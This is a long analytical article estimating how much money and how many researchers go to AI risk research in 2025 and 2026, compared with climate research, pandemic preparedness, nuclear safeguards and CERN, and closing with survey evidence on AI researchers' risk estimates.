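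The 2025 figure of $409 million is less certain. Manifund added up the public grants of two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million), and some of the general fund's grants may have nothing to do with AI. With Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, the total for all funders falls from $566 million to $508 million. But $351 million may be too low, because Coefficient's description of it doesn't mention grants for AI policy. The public database also omits some of Coefficient's largest AI grants, and its figure for the general fund fell by $12 million in two weeks as Coefficient changed the dates or categories of grants.

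Most of the other money expected in 2026 is uncertain too. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $650 million of the $852 million, and all four figures are targets or estimates. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants, under a programme that also covers biological threats, cyber defence and AI's effects on young people. Longview also funds nuclear weapons policy, and Macroscopic also funds animal welfare. Manifund's own grants database lists $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, not $40 million.

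In other places, Manifund's table understates spending. It gives no 2025 figure for Astralis, even though Astralis gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and it leaves out the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that made eight grants worth $7 million in 2025.

Manifund acknowledges double counting, but it seems to make little difference. Coefficient helps fund BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund has made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's $11 million came from Coefficient, these overlaps would total about $16 million, less than 1% of the 2026 figure. There could be larger overlaps between Coefficient and Longview, because both advise other donors and might each count the same gift.

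The timing of the spending matters more, because much of what funders commit in 2026 will pay for work in later years. Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two years, and its $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, covers three. If all Coefficient grants covered two years, with half the money spent in the year of the award, its grantees would spend (351 + 1,000) ÷ 2, or $676 million, in 2026. If all grants covered three years in equal parts, they would spend (168 + 351 + 1,000) ÷ 3, or $506 million. Actual spending in 2026 may be only half to two-thirds of the headline $1 billion.

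### How much of the donors' money pays for research

Manifund doesn't divide its totals by type of work, and some of the money doesn't pay for research. By November, BlueDot had given out $9.2 million, including $5.7 million to 95 people who were changing careers. Astralis focuses on international cooperation and on building up safety and governance organisations in Asia and Europe. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, among other things. Grants for such aims can pay for policy research, lobbying or both. About 86% of the fund's 2025 grants went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

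A low estimate of spending on AI risk research in 2026 is about $330 million. This counts only the large grants that Coefficient Giving has named and $20 million from Schmidt Sciences, which pays for academic research. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. With the grants to Redwood and Epoch, its named grants total $308 million, or 31% of the expected billion.

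Fewer grants are named for 2025, so the low figure is based on the assumption that the same 31% of Coefficient's $351 million went to research. That is $108 million, and Schmidt's $10 million brings the total to about $120 million. Both low figures leave out all smaller research grants, so the true amounts must be higher.

The high figures, $566 million in 2025 and $1,852 million in 2026, come from counting every dollar on Manifund's list as research, so they are certainly too high. The range is very wide, but narrowing it would require reading and classifying several hundred grants, much as Overland and Sovacool did for climate research.

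### Governments

The British government's AI Security Institute tests new AI models for dangerous abilities and researches how to control them. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), allotted it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that (about $88 million and $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate). The institute has more than 100 technical staff and, according to DSIT, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

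In the October 2026 Budget, the government gave the institute another £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Without it, a budget fixed at £60 million a year for four years would have shrunk after inflation. The reports don't state how many years the £120 million covers, but another item in the package allows a rough estimate. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promises £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs and industry, while CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* gives a total of £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. If these are the same programme, the money lasts a little over two years. On that schedule, the institute would get about £52 million a year extra, raising its annual budget to £112 million, or $150 million. Spread over four years, the extra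 money would be only £30 million a year.

The institute's share is part of a package that the government puts at about £600 million. The items that CNA lists add up to £621 million:

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity laboratory and countermeasures against pathogens | 165 |
| Cyber defence | 130 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Investment in British robotics and manufacturing companies | 60 |
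| AI research and procurement contracts | 60 |
| Local AI projects run by regional mayors | 30 |
| Research on AI's economic impact | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
| Prize for AI solutions to public policy problems | 15 |

Only the funding for the institute and for economic research, totalling £143 million or 23% of the package, clearly goes to AI risk research. The biosecurity laboratory is harder to classify because it would count if it studied how AI helps people make pathogens, but its announced purpose is to use AI to detect biological threats, whatever their origin. Professional Security also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control. Researchers could learn a good deal from its investigations, but this count excludes the unit because emergency response is mitigation rather than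 research.

The AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £27 million, or $36 million, in February 2026. The fund had just awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in 8 countries, and planned a second round for the summer. The first grants averaged at most about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund, and other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Some of the money is already in the donors' totals, so adding the project as a separate item would count that part twice.

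The institute's counterparts abroad started with much smaller budgets. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own, about US$7 million a year. The American centre also works with the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation on AI Forge, a programme for university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Manifund reports that awards in the programme's second cycle are about $1.5 million each. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient, told Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, so some may not spend all they receive.

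The low estimate of government spending in 2025 is $88 million, the British institute's budget. The high estimate, $105 million, adds the American and Canadian amounts. For 2026, the low estimate is $80 million, the institute's ordinary budget. The high estimate is about $167 million, which assumes that the new British money lasts just over two years and that the American and Canadian budgets have not changed. Both high estimates leave out China, Japan, the European Union and most university research that governments pay for without labelling it as AI safety, so the true total could well be above them.

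### Companies

The biggest gap in the count is research inside AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish regular figures for how many people they employ on safety research, how much they spend on it, or how much computing power it uses.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team within a year. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything near that share.

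Outsiders can only estimate how many safety staff the AI companies employ. A count from September 2025 had 90 technical safety researchers at four companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) assumed that an industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the 90 would cost $27 million a year. Pay and computing budgets have risen steeply since 2017, so this is a large underestimate.

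Company accounts allow a rough high estimate of spending on AI risk research. Anthropic had more than $12 billion of operating expenses last year, according to CNA. If 1% of that went to research on large-scale harm, the total would be $120 million, more than the British institute's annual budget. At 5% it would be $600 million, more than all the donors on Manifund's list gave in 2025. Nobody outside the company can say whether either percentage is close, and the other companies are equally hard to judge, so company research may be the largest part of the field's spending or a fairly small part.

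Even a company that wanted to report its spending on safety research would have to decide what counts. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful to customers and may also make it safer, and the same team often works on both goals. A company that classified all such work as safety research could report a very large budget without doing anything new.

Companies say more about what they give to others. The largest recent pledge came in October 2026, when Nvidia promised computing for safety research in Britain. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) values it at about $50 million a year for five years. British cloud companies will provide the computing, but which ones and on what terms was not yet settled. Researchers at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College will use it to study the safety of AI agents, the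 security of openly released models and defences against attacks. Nvidia also plans to invest in five British start-ups, but one makes tools for quantum computers and two develop AI for biology, so those investments should not be counted as spending on AI risk research.

The Nvidia pledge is for computing, not cash, so a university can't use it to hire anyone, and its stated value depends on how Nvidia prices the machines. The same is true of the model credits worth up to £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic offered to the British biosecurity programme. Cash gifts are much smaller. Mercor, which supplies expert labour for training AI, has committed $5 million to safety research, partly in its own experts' time. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up a safety fund of over $10 million in 2023, but the fund made no grants in the first ten months of 2026 and appears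 to be winding down, according to Manifund.

### People

The field is usually estimated to have about 1,100 full-time staff, 600 of them in technical AI safety research and 500 in governance, policy and other work. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, gives these figures for 2025. They come from a September 2025 count of organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, which is also the source of the company figures above. The compiler found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website. He had estimated 400 people for 2022, 300 of them technical.

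Some entries are wrong. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. It gives the British institute 50 technical staff, while the institute reports more than 100. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its technical staff at 18, while the list has 10. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25 people, but someone there thought that only about a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI.

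The method also misses several Chinese institutes, as well as university researchers who study safety but don't call their laboratory a safety laboratory. These omissions probably outweigh the overcounting, so 1,100 is better read as the number of staff at known AI safety organisations than as the size of the field.

But many of those 1,100 don't do research. The 489 people on the non-technical list include 50 at the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, and 20 at the protest group PauseAI. Only 181 are at organisations classed as research or forecasting, and 15 of those work for a grantmaker. Subtracting those 15 and adding the 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute listed under governance, gives 206. The technical list has 620 active staff, but at least 48 work for training programmes or shared offices, and 10 are from the smaller of the two Apart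 entries. Removing both groups leaves 562. The low estimate of the number of researchers is therefore about 770.

EA Crux Project cites a high estimate from 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people", including researchers in universities and the large AI companies. That agrees with Qureshi's figure of a few thousand, but it includes people working on the main risks from AI in any role. A high figure of 3,000 researchers is therefore only a rough interpretation of the estimate.

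Newer counts are scarce. *A genealogy of AI safety* maps about 115 organisations, the same number as the two 2025 lists combined, and may well draw on the same data. The field has grown since. At the recent growth rate of 25% a year given by EA Crux Project, the 1,100 would have become almost 1,400 by the autumn of 2026. Some organisations are growing much faster. BlueDot went from 6 to 20 staff in six months, according to Manifund, and Coefficient Giving says that Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity.

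The headcount seems low for the amount of money donated. Companies and governments employ roughly 250 of the 1,100 people. If the $566 million that donors gave in 2025 supported only the other 850, each would have received about $670,000, far more than most research organisations spend per person. Many grants cover several years, and some of the money goes on computing, events and training, which explains part of the gap. The rest of the gap is probably due to people the count missed.

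### Publications

Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 1 to 3% of AI publications deal with safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found that about 2% of papers from 2017 to 2022 did. Both figures describe the field before most of its recent growth in funding, and there seems to be no comparable figure for 2025 or 2026.

Publication counts also measure this field poorly. A broad search for safety papers includes studies of how accurately image classifiers label blurred pictures, which may have little bearing on large-scale harm. Much AI risk research appears only on company websites, in blog posts and in government reports, which academic databases often miss.

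### The totals, and the growth since 2017

| | Low | High | What the two figures assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors, 2025 | $120 million | $566 million | Low: 31% of Coefficient's grants plus Schmidt Sciences. High: all giving is research |
| Governments, 2025 | $88 million | $105 million | Low: Britain only. High: adds the United States and Canada |
| Companies' own research, 2025 | $27 million | $600 million | Low: 90 people at 2017 costs. High: 5% of Anthropic's expenses and nothing for other companies |
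| **All three, 2025** | **$235 million** | **$1.3 billion** | |
| Donors, 2026 | $330 million | $1.85 billion | Low: four named Coefficient grants plus Schmidt Sciences. High: all giving is research |
| Governments, 2026 | $80 million | $167 million | High: adds new British money and the other two countries |
| **Donors and governments, 2026** | **$410 million** | **$2.0 billion** | |
| Researchers, 2025 | 770 | 3,000 | Low: staff of known research organisations. High: includes universities and more company staff |
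| Share of AI publications, 2023 estimate | 1% | 3% | |

The high figure for companies is an illustration rather than an estimate, so the total that includes it is no more reliable. The 2026 rows include the full value of grants awarded that year, even when the money will last several years. The table excludes Nvidia's computing because little of it can have reached researchers before 2027.

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts the whole field's spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, less than a single medium-sized grant today. Almost all of it went to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. In 2016 MIRI, still the largest research group, had seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers. The forecast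 for 2017 was $10.5 million, though later accounts usually put that year's spending at about $9 million.

Funding rose 54-fold, or 65% a year, from $10.5 million in 2017 to the $566 million that donors gave in 2025. If donors give $1,852 million in 2026, the rise since 2017 will be 176-fold, or 78% a year. Growth is slightly faster if the starting figure is $9 million. The early figures include research inside companies, which Manifund's totals leave out, and they count money when researchers spend it rather than when donors give it. If we assume Coefficient's grants last two years, and count the $676 million its grantees would spend in 2026 instead of its full $1 billion, the rise is still about 145-fold.

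The number of people has grown far more slowly than spending. According to the 2025 count, technical staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. Part of the difference comes from what researchers cost. In the 2017 analysis, someone who moved from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much, without necessarily doing ten times as much for safety. Several researchers had already made such moves, so the growth in spending overstates the growth in research.

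Nearly all the money is recent. Manifund (2026) also runs Trace, a grants database that includes estimates where funders don't report what they give. By November 2026, it had recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007, about twice what donors are expected to give in 2026 alone. In Cotton-Barratt's model, where the value of an extra dollar depends on everything invested so far, AI risk research is still a very young field.

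## How the two efforts compare when like is set beside like

Climate research gets 2 to 20 times as much money a year as AI risk research, depending on the year and on how broadly one defines the latter. Other comparisons give ratios from less than 1 to several thousand. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to like for like.

| What is compared | Climate | AI risk | Climate ÷ AI risk |
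|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending in a year (AI figure for 2025) | $4.2 billion | $235 million to $1.3 billion | 3 to 18 |
| Research spending in a year (AI figure for 2026) | $4.2 billion | $410 million to $2.0 billion | 2 to 10 |
| Research spending since the field began | $82 billion | $1.1 billion to $3.5 billion | 23 to 75 |
| Researchers | 9,000 to 15,000 | 770 to 3,000 | 3 to 20 |
| Research spending ten years after the field began | $1.0 billion | $235 million to $1.3 billion | 0.8 to 4 |
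| Research as a share of investment in the activity that creates the risk | 0.45% to 0.9% | 0.06% to 0.28% | 1.6 to 16 |

The research budgets in the climate column are in 2023 prices and cover only the United States, because no other country has a comparable long series of data. If all other countries together spend as much as the United States, every ratio in the table doubles.

### Research spending this year

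The simplest calculation divides the last American total, $4,247 million for fiscal 2023, by the donations on Manifund's list:

- 2025: 4,247 ÷ 566 = 7.5
- 2026: 4,247 ÷ 1,852 = 2.3

The climate figure is the same in both lines. The ratio falls because AI donations are expected to more than triple in a year.

That expectation could be wrong. Between a summer edition of its list and the November edition, Manifund cut its 2026 estimate for Longview from $350 million to $200 million and raised its estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund from $30 million to $64 million. And if Coefficient Giving's grants last two years, donors fund about $1,528 million of work in 2026, and the ratio is 2.8.

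The American total is three years old. For fiscal 2026, NASA's Earth science division and NOAA's research office together have $2,787 million. That sum leaves out the National Science Foundation and includes some work that has little to do with climate. It is 1.4 times the high AI figure for the same year and 6.8 times the low one. The House committee's bill would cut the two budgets to a combined $1,945 million in 2027, slightly below the high AI figure for 2026.

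Comparing only grants excludes most satellites and government laboratories from the climate total. Using a short list of search terms, Overland and Sovacool found an average of $1.1 billion a year in grants from 1990 to 2018, or 1.9 times what AI donors gave in 2025. With a longer list that included energy technology, they found $2.1 billion, or 3.7 times. These two ratios are the closest the grant data come to comparing the efforts without and with remedies. Governments and companies also develop energy technology in their own laboratories, so a full count that included remedies would give a ratio well above 3.7.

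AI risk research gets fewer resources than climate research on every measure in the table for 2025 and 2026. But the annual gap is a factor of 2 to 18, much smaller than people commonly claim, and at the low end of that range it could close within a year or two.

### Everything spent so far

Extending the American series from 2018 to 2023 raises its total from about $65 billion to $82 billion. Manifund's grants database records $3.5 billion for AI safety since 2007, which gives a ratio of 23. If only 31% of the donations paid for research, as in the low estimate for 2025, the AI total drops to $1.1 billion and the ratio rises to 75. A grants database also omits most of what companies and governments spend on their own staff. If that spending has equaled the donations, the ratio is about 12.

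Older totals give far larger ratios. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an outside analysis that puts the funder's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million, and $82 billion is about 240 times that. The $336 million is probably too low, since Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million, half that amount, in 2024 alone. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists only $63.6 million from Coefficient Giving for that year. Coefficient's figure includes security work and training, which may explain part of the gap.

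The accumulated total matters most for the claim about the next dollar, because Cotton-Barratt's model counts everything invested so far. A ratio of 23 makes the next dollar 23 times as useful in AI risk research only if returns follow a logarithmic curve and doubling either field would do equal good. On the square-root curve that Wagner-Döbler found in new fields, the advantage is √23, or 4.8 times. On the curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's grants, it is about 3.3 times.

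### Researchers

There seems to be no count of the world's climate researchers, so the figure in the table is an estimate from budgets. In 2006 and 2007, 29% to 36% of the American climate research budget went to observations from space. Subtracting the same share from the 2023 budget leaves $2.7 billion to $3.0 billion. If a researcher costs $200,000 to $300,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 9,000 to 15,000 people.

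The upper cost comes from the 2017 analysis of AI safety spending, which used it for researchers in industry. The lower cost is a guess for universities. The estimate is too high for the United States, because part of the money buys ships, instruments and computer time, and too low for the world, because it leaves out every other country.

Sovacool, Daniels and AbdulRafiu assembled a dataset of research-council grants with 45,200 climate and energy projects, 15 to 59 times the number of AI risk researchers. This is only a rough check, because many of those projects ended years ago and one person can lead several.

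The AI headcount is uncertain too. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) supplied the count of 1,100 staff, but one reader thought it left out dozens of organisations doing at least some work on AI safety. Its compiler replied that he had not come across them and would add them, which would lower the ratio.

A headcount is the most useful comparison for someone choosing a career, and rising pay doesn't distort it the way it distorts the money figures. A proper count of climate researchers would make the comparison much stronger, because the current estimate of their number comes from the climate budget and so can't serve as independent evidence of the gap.

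### The two fields at the same age

Climate research leads partly because it is the older field. One way to correct for this is to compare the two fields at the same age, counting climate research from the 1979 Charney report and AI risk research from the first grants by large foundations. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records one of these grants, $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy in August 2015.

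Fiscal 1990 began ten years after Charney's report. The American programme had $1,028 million that year, in 2023 prices. Ten years after the 2015 grant, AI risk research had between $235 million and $1.3 billion:

- Low AI figure: 1,028 ÷ 235 = 4.4
- High AI figure: 1,028 ÷ 1,271 = 0.8

So the two fields were similar in size at the same age. In 2026, donors alone are expected to give AI safety 1.8 times what the American climate programme had in 1990.

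NASA had $763 million of the 1990 budget, and much of that went into designing satellites. AI risk research has no equipment on that scale. The other agencies had $265 million between them, close to the low figure for AI risk research in 2025.

The result depends heavily on the starting dates. If AI risk research is dated from 2005, when a few people were already worried about the problem, then climate research in 1990 is compared with AI risk research in 2015. The whole AI risk field spent $3.3 million that year, and climate research would have spent about 300 times as much. Dating climate research from Keeling's first measurements in 1958 would instead make AI risk research look better funded by comparison, since the United States still had no national climate research programme ten years later, in 1968.

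Counting from 2015, this comparison gives little support to the complaint that the world is responding to AI risk more slowly than it did to climate change. But that is reassuring only if researchers have as much time to study AI risk as they had to study climate change. Charney's successors had four decades to narrow his range for climate sensitivity while the planet warmed by less than a degree.

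### Research as a share of what creates the risk

Bengio and colleagues' comparison of safety research with the rest of AI research also works in money. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, reports the four companies' plans for capital spending, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. The count dates from after their first-quarter results. Setting AI risk research against it gives:

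- Low: $410 million ÷ $725 billion = 0.06%, or $1 for every $1,770
- High: $2.0 billion ÷ $725 billion = 0.28%, or $1 for every $360

The $725 billion figure is now out of date. Amazon has raised its planned spending to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026), and Alphabet has raised its planned spending to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026).

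But not all of the $725 billion is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and all four companies run ordinary online services that need computers. If half of the money is for AI, the range becomes 0.11% to 0.56%. The research figures also leave out the safety work that AI companies fund themselves, and including it could raise the share considerably.

No good total exists for all capabilities spending. The investment series in Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) covers money that outside investors put into private companies, but excludes capital spending, companies' internal research, government funding and all publicly traded companies. Adding it to the $725 billion would count some money twice, because AI start-ups use investors' money to rent computers from the same four companies.

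AI risk research's share of industry spending is about a tenth of its share of publications, which Bengio and colleagues estimated at 1 to 3%. This is partly because a data centre costs far more than a paper. Research on AI risk could therefore double its share of papers and still be a tiny part of what the industry spends.

For climate change, the nearest equivalent to the companies' capital spending is investment in fossil fuels. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that clean energy now gets about twice as much investment as fossil fuels and accounts for around half of the $1.9 trillion that went into cutting emissions in 2024. These figures imply that fossil fuels got about $480 billion. The American climate research budget equals 0.9% of that. The two-to-one estimate may use a broader definition of clean energy. If it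 covers all $1.9 trillion, fossil fuels got about $950 billion and the research budget equals 0.45% of that.

By this measure, climate research is also very small relative to the activity it studies, but AI risk research is even smaller. The measure is relevant to whether AI risk research is under-resourced in absolute terms only if the danger grows with investment. Even then, it does not show how much research is needed, because a risk can threaten more harm without becoming harder to study.

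### Public money for AI risk and for AI in science

Governments are spending much more on using AI than on studying its risks. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced that American agencies would put more than $5 billion into the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The money will pay for research awards, datasets and research facilities (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). If the projects got all the money, they would average about $18 million each, or 12 times a typical award from the AI Forge programme.

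The British, American and Canadian AI institutes have between $80 million and $167 million in 2026. The Genesis commitment is 30 to 60 times that, but it may cover several years. Spread over five years, it would be $1 billion a year, or 6 to 12 times the institutes' budgets.

Most of this isn't capabilities spending, since using AI to search for new materials doesn't make AI itself more powerful. The comparison is about priorities within public budgets. Not all of the money appears to be new. Kovac reports that it will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that Kratsios expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027. The National Science Foundation and NASA are the largest contributors to American climate research, so the programme could also reduce the climate spending in these ratios.

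### Why climate finance and climate philanthropy are poor comparators

The ratios in the thousands come from comparing AI safety funding with climate finance. Climate finance passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024 and reached about $2.06 trillion in 2025, according to a preliminary estimate by Abraham and colleagues. That is about 3,600 times the $566 million that donors gave to AI safety in 2025. It is also 485 times the American climate research budget, so by the same standard climate research is neglected too.

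Nearly 95% of the money for cutting emissions in 2024 went to energy, transport and buildings. Households spent about $330 billion on things like electric cars, heat pumps and efficient appliances. Grants made up only $134 billion of the total, or about 7%. Most of the rest was loans and investments that the funders expect to get back, whereas a research grant is not repaid.

According to *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (Climate Policy Initiative, 2025), the think tank's totals mostly track the deployment of climate solutions, with some support for policy and training. An earlier edition deliberately excluded private research and development. *The Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2023 Methodology* (Climate Policy Initiative, 2023) explains that companies recover the cost of developing a technology in the price of the projects that later use it, so counting both would count the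 same money twice. Climate finance totals therefore omit some of the research that a comparison with AI would most need to include.

Nobody appears to have added up the equivalent figure for AI, which would cover what companies and their customers spend to make deployed systems safer, for example through monitoring, access controls and protection against theft.

Climate philanthropy looks closer to AI safety philanthropy. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to cut emissions in 2024. That is 21 to 33 times what AI safety donors gave in 2025, and 6 to 10 times what they are expected to give in 2026. Helen Mountford, the head of ClimateWorks, says in the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford* that foundations gave $6 billion of the total. Counting only foundations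 lowers the ratios to 11 for 2025 and 3 for 2026.

These comparisons fairly measure how much donors care about each problem. ClimateWorks estimates that climate mitigation receives about 2.1% of charitable giving worldwide. If that figure is based on the midpoint of its range, total giving was a little over $700 billion, and the 2025 AI donations would be about 0.08% of it.

The philanthropic totals are a misleading measure of research funding, though. ClimateWorks counts giving that aims to cut emissions, and much of that isn't research. Comparing only donations also leaves out government money, which pays for most climate research, while including the largest known source of funding for AI risk research.

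### Other international problems

Climate change has an unusually large research programme, and AI risk looks less neglected beside some other problems. The budgets below are round figures.

Pandemic preparedness is probably the closest match to AI risk research, because its research includes inventing remedies. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics, planned to spend $3.5 billion from 2022 to 2026. That is $700 million a year, or 1.2 times what AI safety donors gave in 2025 and less than half of what they are expected to give in 2026. But CEPI is only one funder. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases has had a budget of about $6.6 billion a year, nearly 12 times the 2025 AI safety donations, though much of that goes to diseases that are already common. Coefficient Giving, by contrast,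 allocates far more money to AI than to biosecurity.

The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million (about $175 million) a year from its regular budget on nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. This is mostly monitoring rather than research, so the best comparison is with government testing of AI models. The British AI Security Institute had $88 million for 2025/26, half as much, and with the new money from the October Budget it could have about $150 million a year. The gap is surprisingly small, given that the atomic agency inspects facilities worldwide.

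CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows what governments will pay for shared research that they agree is worth doing, even when it doesn't respond to a danger. Its member states give it about 1.2 billion Swiss francs ($1.5 billion) a year. That is 2.7 times what AI safety donors gave in 2025, slightly less than they are expected to give in 2026, and at least nine times what the British, American and Canadian governments are putting into their AI institutes this year.

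## How well the size of the risk is known in each case

A small research budget is a cause for concern only if the problem is large. Critics of AI risk research argue that nobody has shown the risk from AI to be large, whereas the harm from climate change can be measured. They are right that the evidence differs in kind, although the worst outcomes of climate change are poorly understood too.

### The evidence on climate change

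Scientists know what is warming the planet and how, and they have narrowed the likely warming from doubled carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 °C. They have also measured harm that has already happened. *The burden of heat-related mortality attributable to recent human-induced climate change* (Vicedo-Cabrera et al., 2021) covers 732 places in 43 countries and attributes 37% of their heat-related deaths in the warm seasons from 1991 to 2018 to human-caused warming. The researchers worked out how death rates change with temperature in these places, then recalculated the deaths using the temperatures that models give for a world without human emissions.

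Estimates of future harm are less certain. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimated that a hotter path, reaching 4.1 °C, would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 through the effect of temperature alone. Economists' estimates of the damage to world output at 3 °C range from about 2% to several times that. A *Nature* paper with one of the most cited high estimates, a 19% loss of income by mid-century, was retracted in December 2025 after critics traced part of the result to faulty data from Uzbekistan.

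The worst outcomes of climate change are the least understood. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely sea-level rise of about 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 if emissions are very high, but could not rule out nearly 2 metres, because nobody knows how fast the ice sheets might break up. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had paid too little attention to warming above 3 °C.

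Estimates of the risk to humanity's survival differ even more. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gave climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) within a century. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, John Halstead (2022) struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000. Their definitions differ a little, but not enough to explain the hundredfold gap.

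### What AI researchers expect

AI risk has no equivalent of the temperature record. The evidence consists of expert opinion, laboratory findings, incidents and argument.

The most quoted expert opinions come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives the main figures from its newest results, published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analyzed 1,580 of them. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in the previous survey. The mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered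 gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

People often misquote the result. Aaron Scher of MIRI, speaking in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), said the median view was about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, and the survey doesn't show how respondents divided their estimates between the two.

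The response rate is a more serious weakness. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 51% to about 4%. That extreme is implausible, but the survey alone can't show where between 4% and 51% the true share lies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much selection can matter. Before a Harvard event on the subject, people who had chosen to attend answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' 5%. Some of that gap came from small changes to the question and two more years of AI progress.

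The survey is also dated, since respondents answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. In a newer Cybernews survey, from October 2026, over four in ten researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, but that survey had only 103 respondents, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

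The wording of survey questions also matters. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction pushes people towards treating it as a live possibility. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of its own question produced similar medians in 2023, three of 5% and one of 10%. That is a fair answer about small changes of wording, but all four versions asked about extremely bad outcomes. Another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their main worry in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from that survey that AI researchers are mostly not concerned about it. But someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading.

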